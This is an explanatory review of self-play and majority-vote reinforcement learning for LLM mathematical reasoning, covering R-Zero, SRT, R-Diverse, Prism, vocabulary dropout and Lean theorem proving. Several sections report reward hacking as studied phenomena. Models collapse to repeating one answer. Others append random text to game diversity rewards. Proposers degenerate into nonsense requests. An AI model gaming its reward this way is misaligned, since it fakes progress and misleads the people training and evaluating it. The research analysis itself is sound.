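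Training the proposer raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 3.7 points in the first iteration and the other models' scores by 0.3 to 1.5. In Absolute Zero, rewarding the proposer added 1.4 points over training the solver alone. Training the proposer may matter more in R-Zero because the proposer has to find questions that are the right difficulty and that a vote can label.

The four-billion-parameter model's average score on three general reasoning tests rose from 26.3 to 31.2, although R-Zero trains only on mathematics. The abstract gives this gain as 7.54 points, but the detailed results work out to 4.81. OctoThinker-8B's general score nearly doubled, from 11.7 to 23.0, but training on questions from an untrained proposer had already raised it to 21.3. That earlier gain probably came from the base model learning how to present its answers.

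On Qwen3-4B-Base, removing the repetition penalty alone lowered the mathematics average by 2.3 points. Removing the gate alone lowered it by only 0.7 points, but lowered the general reasoning score by 6.2.

### Harder questions and less accurate labels

Huang and colleagues checked how often the majority was right by comparing its labels with GPT-4o's answers on 200 questions from each of the first three iterations. By this measure, 79 percent of the labels were correct in the first iteration, 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third.

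The questions got harder at the same time. The first iteration's solver correctly answered 59 percent of its own iteration's questions, 53 percent of the second's and 47 percent of the third's. The untrained model did slightly better on the second set than on the first, so difficulty may not have increased steadily. With 200 questions, each figure is uncertain by several points.

A second check used 500 questions and answers from Google's Gemini, and it also covered a version of R-Zero in which one model plays both roles. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

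| Iteration | Two models: mathematics | Two models: correct labels | One model: mathematics | One model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

Gemini's accuracy estimates for the two-model system are 8 to 14 points lower than GPT-4o's. Both judges can make mistakes, so the decline in accuracy is more certain than the level.

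When separate models wrote and answered the questions, the mathematics score fell by 2.6 points in the fourth iteration but stayed above its starting level. When one model did both, the score began to fall after the first iteration. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

Smaller models also peaked sooner. A 0.6-billion-parameter model did best after one iteration, whereas the four-billion-parameter model kept improving for three. Label accuracy fell at almost the same rate for both. About 71 percent of labels were correct after one iteration, and accuracy had dropped to 44 and 42 percent after four. Label accuracy alone therefore can't explain when the decline begins. Huang and colleagues propose that training a model on its own output makes the output less varied and strengthens the model's biases, but they didn't test this. The same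 number of wrong labels might also harm a small model more.

In the third iteration, just over half of the labels were wrong according to Gemini, yet the four-billion-parameter model still gained 0.6 points. So wrong labels don't necessarily lower scores on outside tests. Their effect on an individual question, however, is easy to work out.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the solver answers a question 16 times, giving the same wrong answer 12 times and the right answer four times. R-Zero gives a reward of 1 to answers that match the majority and 0 to the rest, so each wrong answer gets 1 and each right answer gets 0. Some other systems reward each answer by the fraction of answers that agree with it, so each wrong answer gets 12/16 = 0.75 and each right answer gets 4/16 = 0.25. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) classifies EMPO as one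 of these systems.

GRPO converts both sets of rewards into the same advantages:

| Verifier | Reward for a wrong answer | Reward for a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agreement | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Match with the majority | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Known correct answer | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The vote reverses the sign of every advantage. Training with a known answer would strongly reinforce the four correct attempts, but training with the vote suppresses them just as strongly, so the correct answer becomes rarer the next time the solver attempts the question. R-Zero's proposer would receive a reward of 0.5 for writing this question, half the maximum, and 75 percent agreement is still within the range the gate's formula allows.

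Taking more votes doesn't solve the problem, because a larger sample only identifies the answer the model gives most often more reliably, whether or not that answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard argument for majority voting, which assumes that each answer is independently right with a probability p above one half. If p is 0.6, a majority of 11 answers is right about 75 percent of the time, and this approaches 100 percent as answers are added. But if p is 0.4 and all the wrong answers agree, the majority of 11 is right only about 25 percent of the time, and adding answers lowers that figure further.

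Voting is also least informative on the questions R-Zero selects. A label is usually most trustworthy when nearly all the answers agree, but R-Zero discards those questions because complete agreement gives GRPO no training signal. It keeps the ones where the solver's most common answer has 30 to 70 percent of the votes.

### Self-training on human-written problems

R-Zero changes both the questions and the labels, so it is hard to tell which causes a decline. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of the labels by using human-written problems with the answers hidden. Its method, self-rewarded training (SRT), has the model answer each problem 32 times and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the majority. It computes new labels at every step.

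They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another mathematics competition. At its best, SRT roughly doubled the starting model's average score on these tests. When trained on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, or on 919 older AIME problems, SRT matched, within statistical uncertainty, reinforcement learning that used the true answers.

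On the harder DAPO set, SRT at first improved as fast as training with true answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the final score reached with true answers, and then collapsed. Accuracy collapsed similarly on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

The collapse coincided with a sudden rise in the majority-vote reward. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem was. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy for SRT, because a model that always gives one answer always agrees with itself. This reward hacking requires no intention to cheat. Training rewarded agreement, and repeating one answer was an easier way to raise it than solving hard problems.

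*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of training on science problems with majority-vote rewards, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to both a question about dissolving sucrose and a question about the maximum speed of a wheel. Its reasoning had reached the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but it still gave 0 as its final answer. Every attempt ended in 0, so every attempt matched the majority and earned the full reward. GRPO's advantages on such a problem are all zero because the rewards are equal, so the reward would not train the model to return to the correct answers.

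#### Ways to delay the collapse

Three changes helped in the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues:

- **Stopping early.** Scores on all the test sets peaked at about the same step. A validation set of 1 percent of the DAPO problems, or about 174, was enough to choose a good stopping point, though these problems need true answers.
- **Fixed labels.** The starting model voted on all the problems once, and training used those labels throughout. This was more stable than SRT and performed about as well.
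- **Easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of the DAPO set avoided the collapse for three passes through the data and came close to the results of training on the whole set with true answers. Selecting problems by the size of the majority worked too, and it needs no true answers.

R-Zero gets some of the protection of fixed labels, because its labels don't change while the solver trains within an iteration. But the updated solver labels the next iteration's questions, so earlier errors can influence later labels. R-Zero also rewards the proposer for questions whose most common answer gets half of the solver's votes. This is nearly the opposite of what worked for SRT, where Shafayat and colleagues kept the problems with the largest majorities.

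### When confidence tracks correctness

He and colleagues explain both the early improvement and the later collapse by what the model believes before training. Let p be the probability that the model gives its majority answer to a problem. If an update fully optimises the majority-vote reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous policy, the new probability is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

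The formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). In the example with 12 wrong answers and 4 right ones, the odds of the wrong answer start at 3 to 1. With β = 1, they rise to about 8 to 1 after one full update and 22 to 1 after two, which raises the wrong answer's share from 75 percent to 89 and then 96 percent. A real update moves the odds in the same direction, but only part of the way.

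He and colleagues prove that the model eventually gives its original majority answer every time, a process they call sharpening. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each update makes it more common. Sharpening makes a single attempt as reliable as the majority vote, which helps if the majority answers are mostly right but entrenches mistakes if they are mostly wrong.

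They checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time. The reward was the model's confidence in its own text, which should sharpen its preferences the same way a vote does. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

#### How long training stays useful

He et al. found the same rise and fall as Shafayat et al. when they trained a smaller, newer model on the full DAPO set. They tested five intrinsic rewards and tuned the main training settings for each. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

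Majority voting was one of the two rewards that declined most slowly. Rewarding the total probability of a response led the model to write very short answers, because each additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led it to repeat words that were easy to predict. Majority voting avoids these problems because it compares only the final answers.

The results depended heavily on the starting model. With majority-vote rewards on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model, more than 80 percent of rewards were accurate throughout the run. A reward is accurate if grading against the true answer would have given the same reward.

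He and colleagues turned this into a test of whether a model is ready for such training. They count the training steps until fewer than 1 percent of the model's rewards are accurate. Across seven models, the count ranged from 14 to 195, and models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. The test needs far less computation than a full training run. Seven models are too few to establish a general threshold, and for now the only way to learn how long the training will last is to run it.

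#### The number of problems

Collapse also depended on how many different problems the model saw. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. With 32 problems, the model settled on an answer to each one and then had little left to learn, so its general behaviour hardly changed. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and they suggest that a constant supply of new problems drives a model toward giving the same answer to every problem.

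This is awkward for self-play, which is meant to supply new problems. R-Zero's proposer generates 8,000 candidates in each iteration, many times more than the largest set on which training stayed stable. The comparison is only suggestive, because R-Zero filters its questions and keeps their labels fixed, but it is a reason to expect instability when the loop runs for long.

#### Wrong votes can still help

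In one experiment, He and colleagues selected 32 problems for which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. Training the model with its majority answers as labels still improved its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, although none of the labels was correct after 100 steps.

They attribute this to sharpening that carries over to other problems, where the model's most frequent answer may be right. As evidence, they trained the model separately on six problems with mostly wrong rewards, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right each time. However, these were the same two problems whose answers had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually favorable choices. The model may also have learned something that doesn't depend on the answer, such as finishing its reasoning and stating a result in the required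 format.

Either explanation would account for why R-Zero kept improving when about half of its labels were wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which studies when a vote can replace verification, says the conditions for successful training without labels are unsettled.

### Two related designs

*Self-Questioning Language Models*, also from August 2025, uses the same majority-vote reward for the solver but a simpler one for the proposer. A question earns 0 if the solver's answers are all the same or all different, and 1 otherwise. If nine of ten answers agree, the question earns 1, compared with 0.2 in R-Zero. One model plays both roles, and the only human input is a prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems.

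For programming, the proposer also writes five unit tests, small programs that check whether the solver's code returns the expected output. The solver's reward is the share of tests its code passes. These tests replace the majority vote, but the proposer may have written the wrong expected outputs.

The experiments used three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Results below are percentages, and post-training results are averaged over three runs. The format baseline rewards the solver for the form of its answer rather than for agreeing with the majority vote.

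| Test | Before | Format baseline | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| Linear equations | 44.0 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
| Codeforces programming | 32.0 | not tested | 39.1 |

The format baseline produced more than two-thirds of the gain on linear equations but less than a quarter on multiplication, so on multiplication the model seems to have learned something from the vote beyond formatting. Voting works well for multiplication because the model was already right about four times in five and its occasional wrong answers were unlikely to match.

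*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to open-ended instructions, where a simple vote is useless because two good answers rarely match word for word. The solver's reward comes from a learned reward model instead. In the first version, LSP-Zero, the proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score, which makes the game zero-sum and favors impossible requests. After 1,000 iterations, one request was for a working submarine supplied by a 12-litre scuba tank.

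A penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages meaningless requests, but in some runs the game still degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code obviously didn't help.

To remedy this, Kuba and colleagues added a quality score. A frozen copy of the starting model gives each exchange up to seven points, including points for a clear instruction and for a response that answers it. Both roles receive the score, so the proposer now loses reward if it writes nonsense, and the game is no longer zero-sum. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

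The benchmark results are less informative about the remedy. Against the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GPT-4o as judge, the trained model won 40.1 percent of comparisons without the quality score and 40.6 percent with it. Reinforcement learning on instructions from the Alpaca dataset reached 40.9 percent. The original model wins a third of comparisons with itself and ties another third. These runs used a different reward model from the one that led to the Python answers, so the half-point difference doesn't measure how well the quality score prevents that failure.

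### The case for majority voting

The gains that voting produces early in training also appear on outside tests with known answers. The best evidence comes from SRT, which Shafayat and colleagues compared with training on the true answers to the same problems. They found no clear difference on two of the three datasets. SRT also needs no more compute than training on true answers, since reinforcement learning already requires many attempts at each problem.

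R-Zero can also help when some labels are available. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with R-Zero and then on labelled mathematics problems, and it scored 2.35 points higher than when they used the labelled problems alone. The R-Zero model had more training in total, so extra training of any kind might have produced part of this gain. Invented questions are still a practical way to provide that training when labelled problems run out.

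Collapse is less of a problem if the people running the training can predict it. They can stop after a few iterations, keep a small labelled set for validation, or restrict training to questions with large majorities. None of these lets the loop improve forever, but a one-time gain of five or six points is still useful.

The strongest argument for voting is that many fields have no outside way to check answers. A scientific question may have a definite answer that nobody has worked out, and no program can confirm a solution written in ordinary language. Training only with a grounded reward would exclude most of these subjects. The experiments support this argument only indirectly, because they mostly concern mathematics, where the researchers could look up the answers to see what had gone wrong.

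Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Huang and colleagues chose mathematics because its answers are short and objective, and they acknowledge that R-Zero isn't suited to creative writing or dialogue. Among subjects that lack a checker, R-Zero therefore suits only those with short, definite answers that nobody has labelled.

For some of these subjects, a model may be able to check an answer more reliably than it can produce one. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They trained two small Qwen3 models using the models' own judgements of whether each solution was correct. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the solver began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. Countdown is an easy case because checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic. Judging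 a long argument in history or medicine may be as hard as writing it, and a model that makes a mistake in the argument could easily repeat it when checking.

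## How the invented questions become repetitive

R-Zero's majority-vote labels become less accurate as training continues, and its questions become repetitive. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) prints five questions from an R-Zero run that all ask for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another. In four of them, the first polynomial is x^n + x^(n−1) + … + x + 1. These four can be solved with the same rule, that n + 1 must be a multiple of 3, 4 or 8, depending on the second polynomial. The other question has no answer, because x^n + 1 is never divisible by x² + x + 1.

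Repetition is a form of task drift, in which the proposer shifts during training away from writing useful or valid problems. In R-Zero the drift is mostly a loss of variety, but in theorem proving the problems can also become needlessly complex.

The proposer's reward encourages repetition. A question that earns a high reward by dividing the solver's votes will probably divide them again with new numbers, and GRPO makes the kinds of question that earn high rewards more likely. Yu and colleagues add that a proposer sampling from its own most probable outputs favors tidy, familiar tasks and produces few rare ones.

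Ordinary software settings can also cause repetition. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own text, generated with vLLM, a program that many self-play loops use. When they gave vLLM one fixed random seed for a batch, every request received the same random draws, and the next generation reused them. After three generations of this, one model had learned a phrase that still opened 46 percent of its samples after they corrected the seeds. The experiments didn't involve a proposer and solver, but they are a reason to check the sampler before attributing repetition to the reward.

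### Old questions and new wording

Huang and colleagues designed R-Zero to penalize questions that share word sequences with others in the same batch. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that this penalty fell during training even though the questions became more repetitive. They call this mismatch a "diversity illusion" and attribute it to two weaknesses.

One is that the penalty has no memory, so the proposer can return to divisors after an iteration spent on sequences. The other is that the penalty compares words, while the solver learns from the method that a question requires. Here are two questions written to show the difference:

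- A farmer counts 35 heads and 94 legs among some chickens and rabbits. How many rabbits are there?
- Cars and motorcycles fill a garage. If it holds 50 vehicles with 128 wheels in total, find the number of cars.

The two questions share only the words "a" and "and", and no two-word sequence appears in both, so a measure of shared sequences scores them as unrelated. But both can be solved with the same equations. Let x be the number of chickens or motorcycles, y the number of rabbits or cars, n₁ the total number of animals or vehicles, and n₂ the total number of legs or wheels. Then x + y = n₁ and 2x + 4y = n₂, so y = n₂/2 − n₁. The answers are 12 rabbits and 14 cars.

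The paper's examples are less clear. It lists three wordings of a question about arranging the letters of MATHEMATICS with no two vowels adjacent, and describes their word overlap as fairly low. But two of them share a run of 14 words and have a BLEU score, R-Zero's measure of overlap, of roughly 0.7 out of 1. R-Zero would probably penalize these two if they appeared in the same batch. The penalty didn't apply because the proposer wrote them in different iterations.

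### Measuring repetition

To compare the questions' solution methods instead of their wording, Li and colleagues use a separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to translate each question into a short Python function that solves it. The function has neutral variable names and no comments, and its default inputs are the numbers from the question, so the farm and garage questions should produce nearly the same program. Another model converts each program into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar programs. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them.

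Repetition within an iteration is measured as the average similarity between pairs of its questions. The measure of repetition across iterations gives equal weight to each new question's similarity to the most similar earlier question and its average similarity to all earlier questions. Both measures rose under R-Zero.

As another check, GPT-4o compared each new question with its three nearest predecessors. It judged 71 percent of R-Zero's questions to be duplicates early in the run and 84 percent at the end. Its instructions count two problems as duplicates if they use the same core technique, such as modular arithmetic, and tell it to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The figures therefore don't mean that the proposer was copying questions word for word, and most problems in a good textbook chapter would also count as duplicates.

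Part of the rise in repetition of old questions is unavoidable. The collection of old questions grows with each iteration, so a new question is more likely to have a close match even if the proposer's habits haven't changed. This growth doesn't affect repetition within an iteration, so the rise there is better evidence of drift.

### R-Diverse: a memory and a measure of skill

R-Diverse changes the proposer's reward in two ways. It replaces word overlap with similarity between solution programs, and it adds a penalty for resembling questions from earlier iterations:

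penalty = ½[s_max − 0.5]₊ + ½[s_mean − 0.25]₊

Here s_max is the similarity to the closest old question, s_mean is the average similarity to all old questions, and [ ]₊ turns negative values into zero. If s_max is 0.9 and s_mean is 0.35, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. That is half the maximum reward for dividing the solver's votes, which is 0.5 in this system. The average matters because a question can differ from each earlier question and still belong to a topic that the proposer has used heavily.

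The memory also supplies old questions for 30 percent of the solver's training set, so that the solver doesn't lose earlier skills when the topics change.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with R-Diverse for five iterations. The smaller model's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.58 to 48.98 after one iteration and 52.59 after five, while the larger model's rose from 49.18 to 56.46 after five. In their R-Zero runs, the smaller model peaked at 49.1 and then fell to 42.9, almost its starting score. The duplicate rate measured with GPT-4o fell from 59 to 53 percent under R-Diverse. The questions still became harder, and each new set had a pass rate near 50 percent for its intended solver.

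Removing parts of the system from the smaller model's training had these effects:

| Version | Mathematics average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Diverse | 52.59 | |
| No memory penalty or replay | 49.62 | −2.97 |
| No memory penalty | 49.88 | −2.71 |
| No closest-question term | 50.60 | −1.99 |
| No average-similarity term | 50.64 | −1.95 |
| No replay of old questions | 51.18 | −1.41 |
| No skill-based measure | 50.50 | −2.09 |
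| No translation into programs | 50.79 | −1.80 |
| No embeddings | 51.05 | −1.54 |

The memory helps somewhat more than the skill-based measure, and their benefits overlap considerably. Either one alone keeps the score near 50, while R-Zero, which has neither, ended about seven points lower.

The smaller differences may be noise. AIME 2025, one of the seven tests, has only 30 problems, and the full system's scores on it went from 11.67 to 2.19, 6.25, 16.04 and 11.04. The overall average rose in the fourth iteration only because of this test. The average on the other six fell by half a point.

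The ICML conference page for *R-Diverse* compares the self-play loop to a student who writes practice exercises but keeps drilling the same trick. Comparing programs that solve the questions is an imperfect way to tell whether two questions rely on the same trick. A question that asks for the smallest n with some property can become a program that tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two such programs may look alike even though solving the questions by hand takes quite different ideas.

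### Rewarding neglected topics

Mishra took a different approach with a system called Prism, which divides mathematics into 128 regions by grouping the embeddings of about 12,500 human-written problems from the MATH dataset. The regions stay fixed. Prism counts how often the proposer visits each one, with recent questions counting more, and carries the counts from one iteration to the next. The proposer's reward is

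r = g × (1 + 5e^(−n/n̄))

where g is a score for difficulty, n is the count for the question's region and n̄ is the average count. The factor in brackets is 6 for a region the proposer has never visited, 2.84 for one with an average count and 1.25 for one with three times the average. The difficulty score is highest when 75 percent of the solver's answers agree and zero below 50 or above 90 percent, so a hopeless question earns nothing however unusual its topic.

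Each iteration also starts the proposer from the latest solver, where R-Zero would continue from the previous proposer. Mishra ran four iterations with Qwen3-4B-Base and measured how widely the questions were spread:

| Proposer | Regions used, out of 128 | Share of questions in the ten busiest regions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 42.4% |

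The region with the most R-Zero questions contained 951, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all of them were polynomial problems like those above. Training had made the proposer's questions less varied.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. Prism scored 81.02 percent on MATH-500 and R-Zero scored 79.60, a difference of about seven of the 500 problems. The reward for neglected topics alone added 0.86 points, while the new starting point alone lowered the score by 0.48. The paper describes evaluating with a single greedy run, but such a run can't produce a score of 81.02 because each problem is worth 0.2 points.

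Mishra says the R-Zero results come from a new implementation, but on five of the seven tests they match the scores Li and colleagues list for R-Zero to two decimal places. A new training run would be very unlikely to match so closely, so the comparison may involve different training conditions as well as different questions.

### Vocabulary dropout

R-Diverse and Prism both change the reward. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the words that the proposer can use. For each batch, the method blocks a new random 15 or 25 percent of the model's tokens (words or pieces of words) by setting their probability to zero. It never blocks the tokens needed to format the question and answer.

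Blocking random tokens in each batch makes it hard for the proposer to rely on a fixed template. If a phrase needs ten different tokens, with no substitutes, and the method blocks each token with probability 0.25, the phrase is available in only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent, of batches. The proposer therefore has to learn several ways of asking a question, and perhaps other questions too.

Dineen and colleagues ran a self-play loop for five iterations with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, with three runs per setting. The loop follows R-Zero but trains the solver on the proposer's stated answers instead of majority-vote labels. They measured the variety of the questions with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of question from their embeddings. For example, 100 questions in four equal groups would score 4 if the questions were identical within each group and had no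 similarity between groups.

Without dropout, most of the change in the proposer came between the first and second iterations. Word overlap stayed nearly constant throughout, so the usual check would have missed it. The next table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics tests and the Vendi score for the questions from all five iterations together:

| Tokens blocked | 4B accuracy | 4B variety | 8B accuracy | 8B variety |
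|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.1 | | 38.9 | |
| None | 38.3 | 52.1 | 39.4 | 42.2 |
| 25%, only while training the proposer | 37.4 | 55.7 | 41.8 | 46.1 |
| 25%, only while writing the solver's questions | 37.8 | 64.3 | 42.2 | 55.5 |
| 25%, in both stages | 36.5 | 70.2 | 43.8 | 57.2 |
| 15%, in both stages | 39.3 | not given | 41.1 | not given |

The larger model gained up to 4.4 points from dropout. More than four-fifths of that gain came from AMC and the two AIME exams, which together have only 100 problems. Its score on MATH-500 fell slightly. The smaller model gained one point with milder dropout and lost almost two with stronger dropout.

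Dropout also made the proposer's answers less reliable, and varied questions are of limited use if training rewards wrong answers to them. In the larger model's first iteration, GPT-4.1-mini judged 62 percent of the answers correct with dropout and 81 percent without it. By the fifth iteration, the figures were 32 and 38 percent. One question was how many seeds Sophie has left if she buys 126 and plants 34 and then 58. The proposer answered 92, while all ten of the solver's attempts gave the correct answer, 34.

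### Does variety cause the gains?

Variety and accuracy rise together in the 8B columns of the table, but they mostly move in opposite directions in the 4B columns. The 4B model's most varied questions led to its lowest score after training, so variety isn't enough on its own. Dineen and colleagues suggest that blocking a quarter of the tokens is too much for a model of this size, which may well be right.

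Accuracy can improve even when the questions become only slightly more varied. Two methods that slow entropy collapse in the proposer raised the 8B model's score by about two points, although the questions barely changed in length, vocabulary or the other features that Dineen and colleagues compared. Blocking tokens only while training the proposer raised the score by 2.4 points but added very little variety.

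The most direct comparison uses the questions to train new models outside the self-play loop. Dineen and colleagues collected the fifth-iteration questions from the 8B runs with and without dropout, had GPT-5-mini solve them and kept those where its answer matched the recorded one. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each set. On seven tests, the copy trained on the dropout questions scored 41.3 and the one trained on the ordinary questions scored 38.2, compared with 30.1 before training.

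Wrong labels can't explain much of the difference, since both sets had passed the same check, and neither can any interaction between a particular proposer and solver. The dropout questions themselves were better practice. But they were longer and contained more numbers, and the procedure didn't match the sets for size or difficulty. The gap also comes mainly from two tests, one of which is AMC, where the difference was four problems out of 40.

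A better experiment would draw several sets from one large collection of correct questions, equal in size, difficulty and length but different in variety. None of the three studies did this. Prism's tests of different reward strengths come closest to showing a dose-response relationship, but the MATH-500 score rose from 78.32 to 79.80 to 81.02 as the weight for neglected topics increased from 1 to 3 to 5, then fell to 78.80 at a weight of 8. The score at a weight of 1 was lower than with no such reward. Mishra doesn't report how varied the questions were at each setting, so we can't tell from the scores whether more variety helped.

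R-Diverse reports the largest gains over R-Zero but includes no test on fixed question sets. Its penalties might help by steering the proposer toward questions for which majority votes are more accurate, but Li and colleagues don't report label accuracy. Replaying old questions also raised its score, so some repetition helps the solver. This makes sense if the problem is spending nearly all training on a few methods, rather than seeing a question twice.

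The studies also disagree about how much of its gain R-Zero keeps after five iterations. Li and colleagues found that the 4B model lost almost all of its gain while the 8B model kept about four points. Dineen and colleagues found that the 4B model kept a gain of eight points and the 8B model only half a point, even though the questions became repetitive at both sizes. Differences in the labels and training settings could explain the disagreement. Repetitive questions don't reliably predict how far a solver's score will fall.

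Better coverage of mathematical methods probably helps a model that can still write sound questions, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the published gains it accounts for.

### Gaming the measures

Once a measure of variety is part of the reward, a model can learn to raise its score without producing more meaningful variety. R-Zero's proposer could lower its repetition penalty by rewording its questions, and in Absolute Zero, extra rewards for unusual programs made no significant difference. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for both correct and varied answers to arithmetic problems learned to give the correct answer, which secured the main reward, and then add random text, which raised its variety score. When the researchers reduced the variety reward for text unrelated to the question, the model added random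 text on the same subject as the question.

Comparing meanings instead of words helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) considers both word-based and meaning-based measures vulnerable to reward hacking, and instead has a language model label each story's genre, style and tone. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) describes a system for optimization problems that gives a bonus to correct solutions that use a rare strategy. The system first checks that the solution uses the strategy it names, so relabeling a solution doesn't earn the bonus.

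R-Diverse and Prism are open to this objection because they use the same embeddings to reward variety and to measure it. Mishra acknowledges the problem and recommends checks with other models. GPT-4o's judgements provide a partial check on R-Diverse, but GPT-4o receives only the three old questions that a similarity search selects, so it will miss a repeat if the search doesn't return the original question.

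Vocabulary dropout doesn't reward any measure of variety, so training doesn't push the proposer to game one. But blocking common words forces the proposer to use others, which raises word-based variety scores almost automatically. Dineen and colleagues therefore also tested whether the questions differed in their logical content, and found more variety there too. The increase also held among the questions that GPT-4.1-mini rated as well posed.

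Diversity scores can mislead even when models aren't trained to maximize them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed a model's creative writing through several stages of training. A word-level score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while a score based on meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories became more similar in meaning even as their wording became more varied. In Liu and Han's experiments, three models became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high, because incoherent text is rarely repetitive.

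## Theorem proving in Lean: what goes wrong in long runs

R-Zero's questions became repetitive while its labels became less accurate, so it is hard to tell how much each change limited the solver. Formal theorem proving avoids the inaccurate labels. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code. Its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic, so a model can submit millions of attempts without getting a false proof accepted.

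Self-play in Lean doesn't need an answer key. The proposer writes only the statement of a theorem, and the compiler can check whatever proof the solver finds. But the compiler can't judge whether the theorem was worth proving, so when such a loop stops improving, the choice of theorems is a plausible cause.

### STP, a self-play theorem prover

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) tries to fix a shortage of correct proofs to train on. The usual way to train a prover is expert iteration, in which a model attempts a fixed list of theorems, keeps its correct proofs and trains on them. Once it has proved the easy theorems, almost every attempt fails. At one point in the paper's experiments, 131 of a model's 2.5 million attempts at 79,000 unproved statements were correct.

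STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) adds theorems that the model can sometimes prove. One model plays both roles, and each round has four steps:

1. The proposer sees a theorem that the model has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (a smaller result) that the proof uses. It writes a related statement.
2. The solver makes 32 attempts at each new statement and at each unproved statement in the dataset. New statements never outnumber unproved ones, so they take at most half of the attempts.
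3. The solver trains on correct proofs of statements with a pass rate below one half.
4. The proposer trains on those of its statements that the solver proved in one to eight of the 32 attempts, as long as the proof used the lemma.

In one case the proposer started from the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1. It generalized this to 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. The new theorem is harder, but you can prove both the same way, by expanding the power and using the fact that x isn't negative.

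Dong and Ma ran 48 rounds of self-play in Lean, starting from a DeepSeek prover. The model generated 3.6 million statements and 241 million proofs. By the end it had proved 28.5 percent of the 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection that a program translated from ordinary mathematical language. The best earlier result, from another team's expert iteration, was 13.2 percent.

A score of 100 percent is impossible because many of the translations are faulty. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and judged only seven of them provable. If that share holds for the rest, the highest possible score is about 54 percent, though the sample is small and the true figure could be from 39 to 69 percent.

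The improvement carried over to other theorems. On miniF2F, a test of high-school competition mathematics, STP's final model proved 61.2 percent of the theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 51.6 percent for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning version of its prover. Leaving the invented theorems out of the final round of training lowered STP's score to 58.3 percent, so they were useful as training data as well as for helping the model prove more of LeanWorkbook.

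#### Early signs of drift

Dong and Ma saw task drift in early experiments. After several rounds, the proposer wrote mostly algebraic manipulations, even when the theorem it started from was about number theory. They attribute this partly to the large number of inequalities in LeanWorkbook. To counter the drift, they match each unproved statement in the dataset to the most similar new statement, and give new statements with more matches more weight in the proposer's training. New statements with no matches get no weight.

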